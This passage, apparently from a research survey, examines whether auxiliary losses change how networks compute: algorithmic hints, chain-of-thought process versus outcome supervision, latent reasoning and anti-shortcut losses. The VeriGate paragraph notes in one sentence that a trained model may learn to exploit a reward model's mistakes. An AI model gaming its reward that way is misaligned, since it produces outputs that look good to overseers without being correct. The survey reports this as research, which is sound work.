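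Scores were again slightly higher without the hints, at 98.7% instead of 94.8% on BFS and 90.1% instead of 86.6% on Bellman–Ford. The figures with hints include runs with slightly different settings, so these small differences are only weak evidence that the hints did harm, but they suggest that the networks had little need of them.

The architecture may be partly responsible. Bellman–Ford keeps a running total of the distance to each node, but the standard attention network uses edge lengths only to set its attention weights and decode the answer, so it has no natural way to add them to a node's vector at each step. A hint loss can't make a network follow steps that its architecture barely allows. Saldyt and Kambhampati had to modify the network before they could compile the algorithm faithfully.

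With a better-matched architecture, a network can learn Bellman–Ford's exact steps without hints. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-layer network trained on a few small graphs with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. Each node takes the minimum over its neighbours' messages, as Bellman–Ford does. The network's computation had 18,240 connections between neurons, and the paper's search method found a circuit of 10 parameters that implements the algorithm, the smallest that theory predicts.

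When a network that computes shortest-path distances was also trained to perform breadth-first search (BFS), it used those distances to decide whether the search had reached a node, rather than learning a separate search. A network can therefore meet a target for one algorithm by using the results of another.

### Networks that fit every hint can still fail

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) show in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* that even fitting hints perfectly does not ensure that a network uses them. They trained 23 networks on BFS from different random seeds, with hints that mark which nodes the search has reached so far. The 6,000 training graphs had at most 16 nodes.

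The researchers tested the networks on chains of up to 64 tightly connected clusters of 16 nodes each. Six of the 23 networks followed the search correctly at first, then marked nodes as reached before the search got to them. They sometimes marked nearly the whole graph at once. Yet all six had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs.

The training graphs could not reveal the fault because 99% of them were at most five steps deep. Across all the training graphs, the search reached only 156 of the 61,200 nodes after the fifth step, so the hints barely constrained what the network did from then on. Depth alone did not cause the failure, since all 23 networks solved sparse mazes more than 400 steps deep.

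The trigger was an input that BFS does not need, the number of neighbours of each node. In the clusters this number was at or above the highest value in the training data, and it gradually pushed the network's vectors towards "reached". Two interventions on the trained networks support this account:

- Setting the input to a typical value for every node repaired all six networks.
- Resetting the vectors every four steps, while keeping the record of reached nodes, repaired five. The sixth failed too early for the resets to help.

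These are causal tests, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than the early decoding of insertion sort. They also show why a perfect fit to the hints doesn't establish that the network follows the steps. The hints specify which nodes to mark, but many rules for updating the vectors produce the same marks on small graphs.

The loss on each hint normally trains the earlier steps too, because its gradient flows back through the vectors, and this may contribute to the failures. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi blocked this flow, so that each hint trained only its own step, none of the 23 networks failed. But the difference between six failures and none is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and blocking the gradient did not prevent failures in two other versions of the network.

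Changing the training data solved the problem more reliably. Adding 200 dense graphs to the original 6,000 removed every failure without any change to the loss. Networks that carried only the record of reached nodes between steps, with no vectors, also solved all the deep test graphs. However, some of the benchmark's own networks, which do not receive the number of neighbours, failed in a similar way, and it is unclear why.

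### Allowing only the algorithm's states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, had already built networks that could not carry arbitrary vectors from step to step. They made three main changes:

- After every step, each node and edge must be in one of a fixed set of states, such as "reached" or "not reached".
- Each attention head picks a single message for each node, so the result does not become blurred in larger graphs.
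- Numbers such as edge lengths are kept separate from the states. They can affect which message a node picks, and the network can move or add them but not transform them freely.

The networks were trained with hints (step-by-step targets) on graphs of at most 16 nodes. On six problems, they then solved every test graph, with sizes up to 1,600 nodes. A pointer graph network (PGN) trained with hints predicted 98.5% of individual pointers correctly for breadth-first search on 1,600-node graphs, but it did not get all the pointers right in any graph.

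This design also allows a much stronger check than probes or patching. There are only finitely many combinations of states and messages, so the researchers could test every possible transition and confirm that the network matches the algorithm. They could therefore guarantee that it follows the algorithm on graphs of any size.

Both the architecture and the hints were necessary for this result:

| States between steps | Hints | Result |
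|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Yes | No better than the standard networks |
| Discrete | Yes | 100% on all six problems |
| Discrete | No | Never perfect, even on validation data (tested only on BFS) |

The discrete networks trained without hints learned a different mechanism. BFS needs only two node states, but the best of these networks used their k available states to number the nodes by distance from the start, which works only up to distance k. Here the hints changed the algorithm as well as the score. However, the evidence comes from one simple problem, and discrete networks are hard to train without hints, so better training might still produce the two-state rule.

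### A sorting network that needs one more loss

Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the same idea to insertion sort. Their network arranges the numbers in a chain, where each can exchange messages only with its neighbours. Unlike the benchmark's hints, its steps include every comparison in the algorithm's inner loop. To insert the 3 in 2 4 6 3 7, for example, the network swaps it with the 6, then with the 4, stops at the 2 because 2 is smaller, and moves on to the 7.

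Each position is in one of six states, which mark roles such as the number being inserted, its left neighbour and the next number to insert. The network receives the result of each comparison as an input, so it has to learn when to swap two numbers and how the states change, but not how to compare numbers.

One of these changes depends on distant information, because the 7 can become the current number only after the inner loop ends, and the last comparison may be many positions away. The designers therefore added a "virtual node" that collects information from the whole chain and sends a summary to every position.

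The loss for each step has three parts:

L = L_state + L_scalar + λ·L_loop

The first two train the network to predict the next states and the new order of the numbers. The third trains a linear head on the virtual node to predict whether the inner loop continues or ends. λ is set to 1, and the head is discarded after training.

After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted all test lists of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, with every state correct. Insertion sort needs about 4,200 comparisons on average for 128 numbers in random order, so even a tiny error rate per comparison would have left many of the longer lists sorted incorrectly. Trained without the loop loss, the same network sorted 0% of the lists at every length, including 16.

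The label for the loop loss adds no information, because the state labels already show when the algorithm moves to the next number. The virtual node also had access to everything it needed. As with the running value in multiplication, the extra loss helped training reach a solution that it had not reached with the other losses alone.

The loop loss also differs from ordinary hints in that it trains the network to represent a value it has to use. A standard network can bypass its hint predictions by using its vectors, but in the sorting network, information that the loop has ended can reach a distant position only through the virtual node.

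The 0% result may exaggerate how badly the network does without the loop loss. Sorting 16 numbers takes about 73 comparisons on average, and one wrong decision can leave the list unsorted. A network that handled each comparison correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would sort only about one list in 2,200. The accuracy of the network's individual state changes would show how close it came to sorting correctly. Repeated runs and longer training would show whether it could learn to sort without the loop loss.

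Another useful experiment would be to remove the loop loss once the network can sort. If the network kept its sorting rule, the loop loss would be needed only to find it. In multiplication, ordinary training could maintain a solution it had failed to find. But when Saldyt and Kambhampati continued to train their compiled networks, some moved away from the correct algorithm, depending on the order of the training data.

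## Does supervising written reasoning change how a language model reaches its answer?

A language model can write out its steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Researchers can grade this text and train the model on it. This training might improve the answers, the written steps or the computation behind the answers. These effects are easy to confuse because a solution with correct steps looks like a record of how the model found the answer.

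For a question x, written steps z and an answer y, the loss on a worked solution is

L = −log p(y | x, z) − log p(z | x)

The first term of the loss trains the answer, and the second is an auxiliary loss on the written reasoning steps. Unlike most auxiliary outputs, these steps are still used after training, when the model writes them and uses them as input for its answer. A higher score can therefore come from different weights or from the extra computation the model does while writing the steps.

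### Right answers and right steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared process supervision with outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For process supervision, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, the model wrote its own solutions and trained on those with the right final answer. In some tests, they also used a reward model, a second network that scores solutions, to help choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

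| Supervision | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome, with reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process, with reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Process supervision barely changed the answers but seems to have improved the steps. In one solution, the outcome-trained model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. It correctly found six a day, then wrote that there are two days in a day, and still arrived at 12. The measured step error rates are noisy, because they come from human ratings of 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed.

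On algebra problems from another dataset, all the models got 60–70% of the answers wrong, with no clear trend by type of supervision. These scores give no evidence that imitating human steps taught the model a more general method. Uesato and colleagues warn that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used step labels only to train reward models. People labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. A reward model trained on these labels chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 21.8% of its choices had the wrong final answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, 27.1% of its choices were wrong, compared with 36.2% for a reward model trained on outcomes. These two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave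 better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of reward model were trained on the same solutions.

The researchers graded the chosen solutions by final answer, so these results don't measure errors in individual steps. Step labels produced a better judge of solutions, but the researchers left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so they didn't test whether step labels would change how a model solves problems.

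### The return to outcome rewards

Prominent published recipes for reasoning models have since relied mainly on outcome rewards, as Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, point out. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned from rewards for the right answer and the right format, whatever its reasoning contained. Its training method, GRPO, has the model write several solutions to the same problem and gives solution i the score

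Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of four solutions are right, the right ones score +1 and the other two score −1. Training then makes every token of a right solution more likely, including the tokens of any wrong step that didn't prevent a right answer.

*VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewarding final answers and using a learned model to reward each reasoning step. An outcome reward is reliable if the answer checker is, but it doesn't identify which steps were useful. A learned reward model can score each step, but it may be biased, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

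Outcome rewards can also teach a model to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a solution's final answer is right. The model reasons before giving its verdict, and checking the steps well makes a correct verdict more likely, so training can strengthen this checking without step labels. Uesato and colleagues had seen a related effect in a reward model trained only on final-answer labels, which agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with final-answer labels only 77% of the time.

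Theory gives a reason why outcome rewards might be enough. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) considers solutions of H steps in which step h earns a reward r_h. Process supervision reveals every r_h, while outcome supervision reveals only their sum:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

The paper shows that the extra data needed to work out the value of each step from the sum grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, H, provided that the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. For 20 steps, a factor of H² would be 400, while an exponential factor of 2^H would be about a million.

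This theorem concerns how much data a learner needs in principle, not whether gradient descent will find the solution. The small multiplication transformer, for example, had all the information it needed but still failed with ordinary training. Any large advantage of process supervision is therefore likely to come from the training algorithm. The theorem also does not establish which mechanism a model learns.

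### Training on the wrong steps

If a model learns to answer by following its written steps, training it on wrong steps should hurt. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to write a search trace and then a path to the goal. The traces came from A*, an algorithm that always explores next the cell n with the lowest value of

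f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go.

For the "swapped" models, the researchers gave each maze the trace of an unrelated maze but kept the correct path. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes. The table shows the share of test mazes for which each model wrote a valid path.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
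|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Without loops | Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same type | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves with loops | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Random walls | Without loops | – | 40.8% | 45.8% |

The models trained on swapped traces did about as well as the others or better on familiar mazes and most unfamiliar ones, although they never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. Training on a mix of correct and swapped traces gave worse results than training on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces need to be consistent but don't have to be correct.

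Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards also made correct answers less likely to come with valid steps. It raised the accuracy of the model trained on random walls and correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Although a single illegal operation is enough to fail a long trace, the fall is too large to dismiss.

These results rule out the explanation that traces help because the model finds the path by carrying out A* in the text, but they do not show that it finds the path without searching. While the model writes a trace about another maze, its activations at each position can still depend on the maze in the prompt. Later positions can attend to these activations, so the trace may provide working space even if its words are irrelevant. The traces may also teach the model general facts about grids, such as which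 cells are next to each other.

*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that written tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass through the network to the next, and that this state doesn't have to match what the words mean in English. That could explain why a strange-looking trace helps when its tokens depend on the problem. It is a weaker explanation for the swapped traces, because their tokens contain no information about the maze. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues more generally against reading such text as a model's thoughts.

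### When the content of the steps matters

The most important qualification comes from Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the maze study. They trained small transformers on iGSM, a set of synthetic word problems in which a program can check every step. The problems involve chains of quantities, such as animals per habitat and organs per animal, and all results are taken modulo 23. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

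Some models trained on traces from other problems, and others trained on traces in which only the tokens in the first part were shuffled.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
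| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Here, swapped traces were no better than no trace. The 81.7% is high only because most of the problems it covers were short. On problems longer than those in training, only models whose traces kept most of their content did much better than guessing.

The results may differ from those on mazes because the two tasks need different kinds of computation. An irrelevant trace gives a model more positions to compute in, but no written intermediate results to build on. A chain of 20 operations needs those results, while a maze may let the model do more of the work in parallel. Nobody has tested this explanation on both tasks with the same model.

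The shuffled traces show that a trace can be useful without being valid. A model trained on traces with 10% of their sentences shuffled was as accurate as one trained on correct traces, even though none of the shuffled traces passed the checker. But most of each trace was still intact, and the shuffled block contained the right names and numbers, so this result doesn't show that the steps are unnecessary.

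Even the model trained only on correct traces wrote invalid traces for 0.5% of its right answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. Nearly half of the invalid traces at 23 operations broke the required format, and about half used the wrong quantity in some step. A wrong quantity can still lead to the right answer if it happens to have the same value as the correct one. So step labels produced almost perfect steps on familiar problems, but the model did not follow a procedure reliably on longer ones.

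The training traces also determined which quantities the model wrote down. Ordinary iGSM traces leave out quantities that the question does not need. After training on them, 99.9% of the model's traces at 15 operations did the same, compared with 40.2% after training on traces that computed everything. Earlier research had taken the short traces as a sign of planning. To test this, Puduppully and colleagues changed the question but kept the problem text. The model then sometimes computed quantities that only the original question needed. It seems to have learned partly to work towards the usual end of the chain.

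*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) varies the correctness of reasoning steps and final answers separately. Its 361 fine-tuned models include some trained on wrong steps with right answers, others on right steps with wrong answers, and others on errors in both. The models also differ in the type of error, where it occurs in the solution, and the share of training examples affected. Comparing these models can show whether a model learns more from the steps or from the answers.

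### A circuit that uses the written step

None of these experiments examined the models' internals. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did so in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* and found that training on written steps changed the circuit. Their task combines two facts. For example, if Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* and was born in Vinci, then the painter of the *Mona Lisa* was born in Vinci. Leonardo is the "bridge" between the two facts.

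The researchers trained eight-layer transformers on artificial facts about 2,000 entities. All the models learned the single facts. They also learned two-step combinations, but only for one group of facts, so combinations of the remaining facts served as the OOD test. Some models had to give the final answer at once, while others learned to write the bridge first:

- Without the step: L = −log p(e₃ | e₁, r₁, r₂)
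- With the step: L = −log p(e₂ | e₁, r₁, r₂) − log p(e₃ | e₁, r₁, r₂, e₂)

Here e₁ is the starting entity, r₁ and r₂ are the two relations, e₂ is the bridge and e₃ is the answer.

Without the written step, the model grokked new combinations of the familiar group but never solved the out-of-distribution ones, even after millions of training steps. With it, the model was almost perfect on the familiar group within about 4,000 training steps and also did much better on the out-of-distribution combinations.

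Yao and colleagues identified the circuits using causal tracing (a form of activation patching) and the logit lens, which translates a hidden state into the word the model would output from it. The model trained without the step found the bridge by layer 5 and used the remaining layers for the second fact. The model trained with the step found the bridge by layer 3 on familiar combinations and by layer 5 on OOD ones. It then output the bridge, and on the next pass looked up the second fact from the bridge and r₂, without using e₁ or r₁.

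Writing out the bridge entity changes the mechanism, which explains the out-of-distribution result well. A model that answers immediately needs the second fact to be stored in its later layers, and training may never have put it there. Once the model has written the bridge entity, it can look up the second fact with the same layers it uses for any single fact.

However, the circuits also differ because the step-trained model runs through its layers twice before answering at test time, while the other model does so once. To partly separate the effect of the second pass from that of the written word, Yao and colleagues ran the step-trained model's layers twice without letting it write the bridge. It could still predict the right answer. The second pass therefore seems to matter more than the written word, although training had to adapt the weights to two passes.

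In a two-layer version of the model, wrong labels in the second step had little effect when they affected less than 20% of the examples, but wrong labels in both steps did much more damage. This doesn't contradict the maze results, because the errors here also changed the final answers, while the swapped mazes kept the right paths.

### The same weights with and without steps

A cleaner way to separate changes in the weights from extra computation is to train a model on written steps and then stop it from writing them. Implicit chain of thought did this for multiplication. Latent reasoning models, a related case, replace the written steps with vectors called "latents". Before answering, these models make several extra passes, each taking the last hidden state from the previous pass as input instead of a word.

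Two common latent reasoning methods, Coconut and CODI, learn from written steps indirectly. Coconut first trains a model on written solutions, then replaces the steps with latent vectors in stages. CODI trains a model that reasons in latent vectors alongside one that writes its steps, and trains their hidden states to match at a key token.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether models benefit from the extra passes, called latents, that Coconut adds before the answer. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about which categories an entity belongs to, GPT-2 Small scored 76.0% when trained only on answers and 98.0% when trained with Coconut. The extra passes do not appear to explain this gain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI models that could answer directly, use latents or write out their steps, all with the same weights.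 On ProsQA and a similar dataset, the Coconut models scored the same with latents as without them, and the CODI models differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The gain on the logic puzzles therefore probably comes from training on the steps, which improved the model even when it answered directly. It is unclear whether the model now uses a new method or applies the old one more accurately.

The extra computation did matter on grade-school mathematics. With the same weights, models scored 3.5 to 29.3 percentage points higher when they wrote out their steps than when they used latents. Whether step supervision helps by changing the weights or by getting the model to write out its steps therefore depends on the task.

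### Do latent steps carry the reasoning?

The decoder loss in *SIM-CoT* trains each latent to encode one written step. With K latents, the loss is

L = λ_step·Σₖ −log p(step k | latent k) + λ_lm·L_answer

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K. On GPT-2, adding this loss to Coconut raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 36.6% to 44.8%, and average accuracy on three OOD sets from 42.6% to 46.9%. Added to CODI, it made almost no difference, with 42.0% rising to 42.6% and the OOD average from 48.0% to 48.3%.

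The loss also made training more stable. When Coconut used five latents, accuracy could collapse to 12.5%. The latents became nearly identical, keeping numbers but losing operations such as plus and minus. Supervising each latent prevented this collapse, so the loss may work partly by helping training reach a usable solution. As with a probe, the decoder's success does not prove that the answer depends on the decoded information.

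Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested whether models depend on their latents by removing them. On ProsQA, the accuracy of Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT hardly changed. Only CoLaR, which trains its latents to match averages of the written tokens' representations, fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. On mathematics, CoLaR's accuracy dropped almost to zero, while CODI on a Llama model still got around 30% right.

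The researchers also added random noise more than 100 times as large as a typical latent. On mathematics, every latent method lost accuracy, but Coconut and CODI kept the most. Stronger step supervision can thus make a model depend more on its latents, although it did not do so for SIM-CoT on ProsQA. CoLaR differs from the other methods in more than its loss, so its results are weaker evidence about supervision than a comparison of CODI with and without the decoder.

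Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent reasoning step at a time to zero. In several models, this changed 10–20% or more of answers to mathematics questions, but mostly under 10% of answers to common-sense questions. A latent step's influence also tended to skip over intermediate steps, while written steps mostly affected the next step.

Setting a model's latents to zero may hurt its performance for reasons unrelated to their content. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a chess model with latents and then with reinforcement learning, which raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing the latents with noise of matching size, or with one fixed vector for every position, made no detectable difference, but setting them to exactly zero reduced legal moves to 9%. A test with zeros alone would have suggested that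 the model relied on the content of its latents. Kshirsagar concludes that the gain lies mainly in the model's weights.

Patching in meaningful values is more informative, and it shows that latents can matter on short problems. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) corrupted part of the input to CODI models, then restored the latents from the clean input. On tasks with two or three steps, this recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the latents carried intermediate results that the models used. Similarly, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found that a CODI model solving three-step mathematics problems stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six latents. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) summarises research suggesting that CODI relies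 more on compressed or shortcut-like routes on longer chains.

These patching studies show what CODI models do after training, but not which part of the training caused it. The best available test would compare CODI models trained with and without SIM-CoT's decoder, since the extra loss is the main difference between them. Researchers could choose pairs with equal accuracy, replace one intermediate value in the latents with another, and check whether the answer changes as the arithmetic predicts. If it changed as predicted only in the models trained with the decoder, the extra loss would have changed how they reach their answers.

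## Do extra losses against shortcuts change what a network relies on?

Some losses against shortcuts change what a network relies on, but several well-known methods raise accuracy on unfamiliar inputs for other reasons. In image classification, most of the gain can come from how the last layer weighs features that an ordinary network also learns. In visual question answering, losses meant to direct a model to the right part of a picture worked just as well when they directed it to random parts. The evidence for a change in what the network relies on is better for losses that train the rest of the network to use an internal value correctly, though further training may remove a mechanism that an extra loss selected.

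### Birds and backgrounds

The path-following shortcut on star graphs came from how the answer was shown to the model during training. Many other shortcuts come from a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures used to train networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, waterbirds appear over water or landbirds over land. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly and get the other 240 wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

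Suppose the last layer of a network receives two features. The bird feature b is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature g is 1 for water and −1 for land. The network answers "waterbird" if

w_b·b + w_g·g

is positive. A waterbird on land has b = 1 and g = −1. With w_b = 1 and w_g = 2, the sum is −1 and the answer is wrong. With the two weights exchanged, the sum is 1 and the answer is right, although the network recognises birds no better than before.

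When adding a loss improves a network's OOD score, the earlier layers may therefore have learned to recognise something new, or the last layer may only weigh the same features differently. Either change makes the network rely less on the background, but reweighting changes only the final step of the mechanism.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a simple way to distinguish the two readings. They trained networks normally, then froze all the other layers and trained a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. They compared this with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Group DRO changes the main loss instead of adding an auxiliary one, but it has the same purpose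 as a loss against shortcuts. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Task | Spurious cue | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour in photographs | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

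The ordinary networks had evidently learned much of what they needed. In a related test on Waterbirds, replacing the scenery with a plain grey background raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background.

However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted only a new last layer to such a network, without first training it on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2%, so Waterbirds is a poor test of which features a network learns from a biased dataset.

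Kirichenko and colleagues ran a more informative test on networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, below. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. In two of the three versions of the task, a new linear classifier could still identify the lower picture accurately from the networks' activations. It did much worse in the version with cars and trucks, the hardest pictures. In a case like that, reweighting is not enough, and a useful extra loss would have to teach the network new features.

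Izmailov and colleagues then applied the same test to networks trained with group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. With a new last layer, the group DRO network scored 90% and the ordinary network 91.1%. Across six image and text datasets, no method for protecting the worst group kept an advantage of more than one or two percentage points after the last layer was retrained. The best group DRO networks gained almost nothing from a new last layer, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

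Weight decay showed a similar pattern. On the hair-colour task, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best setting, but the highest afterward. Weight decay had improved how the networks weighted their features, but not the features themselves.

The retrained layer is a linear probe, so equal scores don't show that two networks recognise birds in the same way.

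Later work also suggests that the effect of shortcuts isn't confined to the last layer. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers. One network was trained on clean data, while chosen blocks of the other learned from data with a spurious cue. They varied the blocks to measure how much each contributed to the loss of accuracy. In four architectures, no single block accounted for all of the loss. Early layers mostly encoded the spurious cue, while deeper layers mostly lost features that were useful on clean data.

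These networks therefore lost some useful information before the last layer. The cue was present in 15 out of 16 training images in one version and 127 out of 128 in the other, and the second version is more extreme than Waterbirds. Tsoy and Konstantinov changed the data, not the loss, so an extra loss might still preserve the lost features, though group DRO does not seem to do so.

### Looking at the wrong part of the picture

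Visual question answering provides a placebo test. Models for this task often answer from the wording of the question, for example by saying "yellow" whenever asked the colour of a banana. The VQA-CP v2 dataset exposes this shortcut because the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, add a loss on the model's sensitivity to each region of the picture, measured as the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the region's features. HINT trains the model to rank regions as people do. SCR penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Both raised test accuracy by eight to ten points, which their designers attributed to better visual grounding, or basing the answer on the relevant part of the picture.

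In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) kept these losses but replaced the human cues. Some models learned to attend to regions that people considered irrelevant, and others to random regions, which in one version changed on every pass through the data.

| Cues | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
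| None (baseline) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

The gain can't come from the content of the cues, because wrong cues worked as well as right ones. The models also seem to have improved in much the same way, since any two versions of the same method were right or wrong together on at least 89% of test questions.

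The fall in training accuracy suggests that the extra losses acted as regularisation. A model that had learned to use the picture properly should do well on both the training and test sets, but these models got worse on the questions they had trained on. Their accuracy also fell from 64.4% to between 59% and 62% on VQA v2, a related dataset where the usual answers are the same in training and test. The extra losses seem to have made the models rely less on guessing from the question, which helps only when those guesses are misleading.

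To check this explanation, Shrestha and colleagues designed a loss with no visual cues at all. It simply trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, alongside the ordinary loss. For the correct answer, with probability p, the two terms add up to

−log p − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 1/2. The penalty therefore discourages the model from being more than 50% confident, even when it is right. Applying this loss to only 1% of the data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, about the same as HINT and SCR.

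With the human cues, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions in 30% of cases for HINT and 20% for SCR, more often than with the other cues. The models thus partly learned the intended sensitivity to relevant regions, but this did not measurably improve their accuracy.

A later paper, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), argues that such experiments underestimate grounding because the cues are poor. Many training and test questions come without the visual information needed to answer them. On another dataset, GQA, the usual way of matching cues to objects marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while a stricter method found only 2.6. If half of the "right" cues are wrong, comparing them with random cues tells us less. The placebo result is therefore evidence against these losses when used with these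 cues, but not against every loss of this kind. When Ross and colleagues penalised the corner pixels in their small coloured images, where the mask was exact, the network did switch rules.

### Training a network to use an intermediate value

A loss can also directly train how a network uses an internal value. Swapping activations between inputs usually serves to measure what a network computes, but *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* uses it to train the network, a method called interchange intervention training. The researchers choose an algorithm and assign each of its variables to a place in the network. They then run both on one input, but replace a variable's value, and the activations at its assigned place, with those from another input. The loss is the difference between the network's output and the algorithm's after the swap.

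The paper's smallest example is a network that computes "and": the answer should be true only if both inputs are 1. It has two hidden units,

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2 and h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

and answers "true" if h1 + h2 − 1 is positive. It already gives the right answer for all four inputs. The chosen algorithm stores x1 in h1 and x2 in h2. One training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on a source input, (1, 0), and record h1 = 0.45.
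2. Run it on a base input, (0, 1), where h2 = 0.5, but replace h1 with the recorded value.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now has x1 = 1 from the source and x2 = 1 from the base, so its answer is "true". The network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so its answer is "false".
4. Use "true" as the training label and send the gradient back through both runs. The source run adjusts the weights behind h1, and the base run adjusts those behind h2.

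This step raises the weights 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.501 and 0.551, and slightly adjusts the bias and the output weights. The same swap now gives 0.13, so the answer is "true". Before the step, 26 of the 32 possible swaps gave the algorithm's answer, and afterwards all 32 did. The network's ordinary answers stayed the same, so its performance on the main task could not have revealed the change.

The paper compares this method with ordinary multi-task training on a harder problem. The input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training set leaves out certain digits at each of those three positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, and the test consists of the missing cases. In multi-task training, linear classifiers predict each digit from the same part of the network that the interchange method uses.

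| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Swaps with the right result (test) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 99.6% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Interchange | 99.6% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange and multi-task | 99.6% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange, same position only | 99.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |
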